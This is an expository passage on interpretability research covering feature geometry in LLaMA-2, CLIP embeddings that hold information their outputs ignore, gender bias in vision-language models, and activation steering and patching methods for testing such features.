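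In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what that shows, arguing that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Vectors in a space with many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and dividing out the covariance can add to this. The causal inner product gives angles a consistent definition, but right angles under it are weak evidence that the model has separated the concepts.

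### Information that the output doesn't reflect

In one example, Ramesh and colleagues used photographs of an apple with a written label attached. When the label read "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith", the kind of apple, 0.02%. Yet images generated from the same embedding usually showed apples and never iPods. The embedding contained information about the apple that barely affected CLIP's comparison with captions.

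The same can happen in systems that pass image vectors to a language model. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four such systems more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, for example because they were facing away. They measured whether the systems' internal image vectors were closer to text embeddings for female or for male. Often the vectors were closer to female, but the system answered "male".

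To test whether CLIP uses a colour direction, a researcher could shift the activations at an intermediate layer of the image encoder from "blue" towards "red" and run the remaining layers. If the encoder uses that direction for colour, the final embedding should match "red car" better and "blue car" worse, and it should still match "car" better than "bus" by about the same margin. A random shift of the same length should change the colour matches much less.

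Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLaMA-2, but only at its last layer. For the text "Long live the", adding a small multiple of the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". In their main experiment, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king", so it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

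Removing a direction is harder to interpret. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere, as the word vectors did for gender. Adding a large multiple of the direction can put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Copying a layer's activity from one real input into the run for another, such as from a red car to a matching blue one, keeps the activity realistic, but it also copies anything else that differs between the two photographs.

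*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation replacement to study gender bias in several systems that answer questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" The layers that process the image accounted for about 30% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 and 44% to 48% in the newer LLaVA-NeXT. In a third system, InstructBLIP, these layers contributed almost nothing when the question named an occupation but dominated when it didn't. The question can therefore affect whether a model uses what its image vectors contain.
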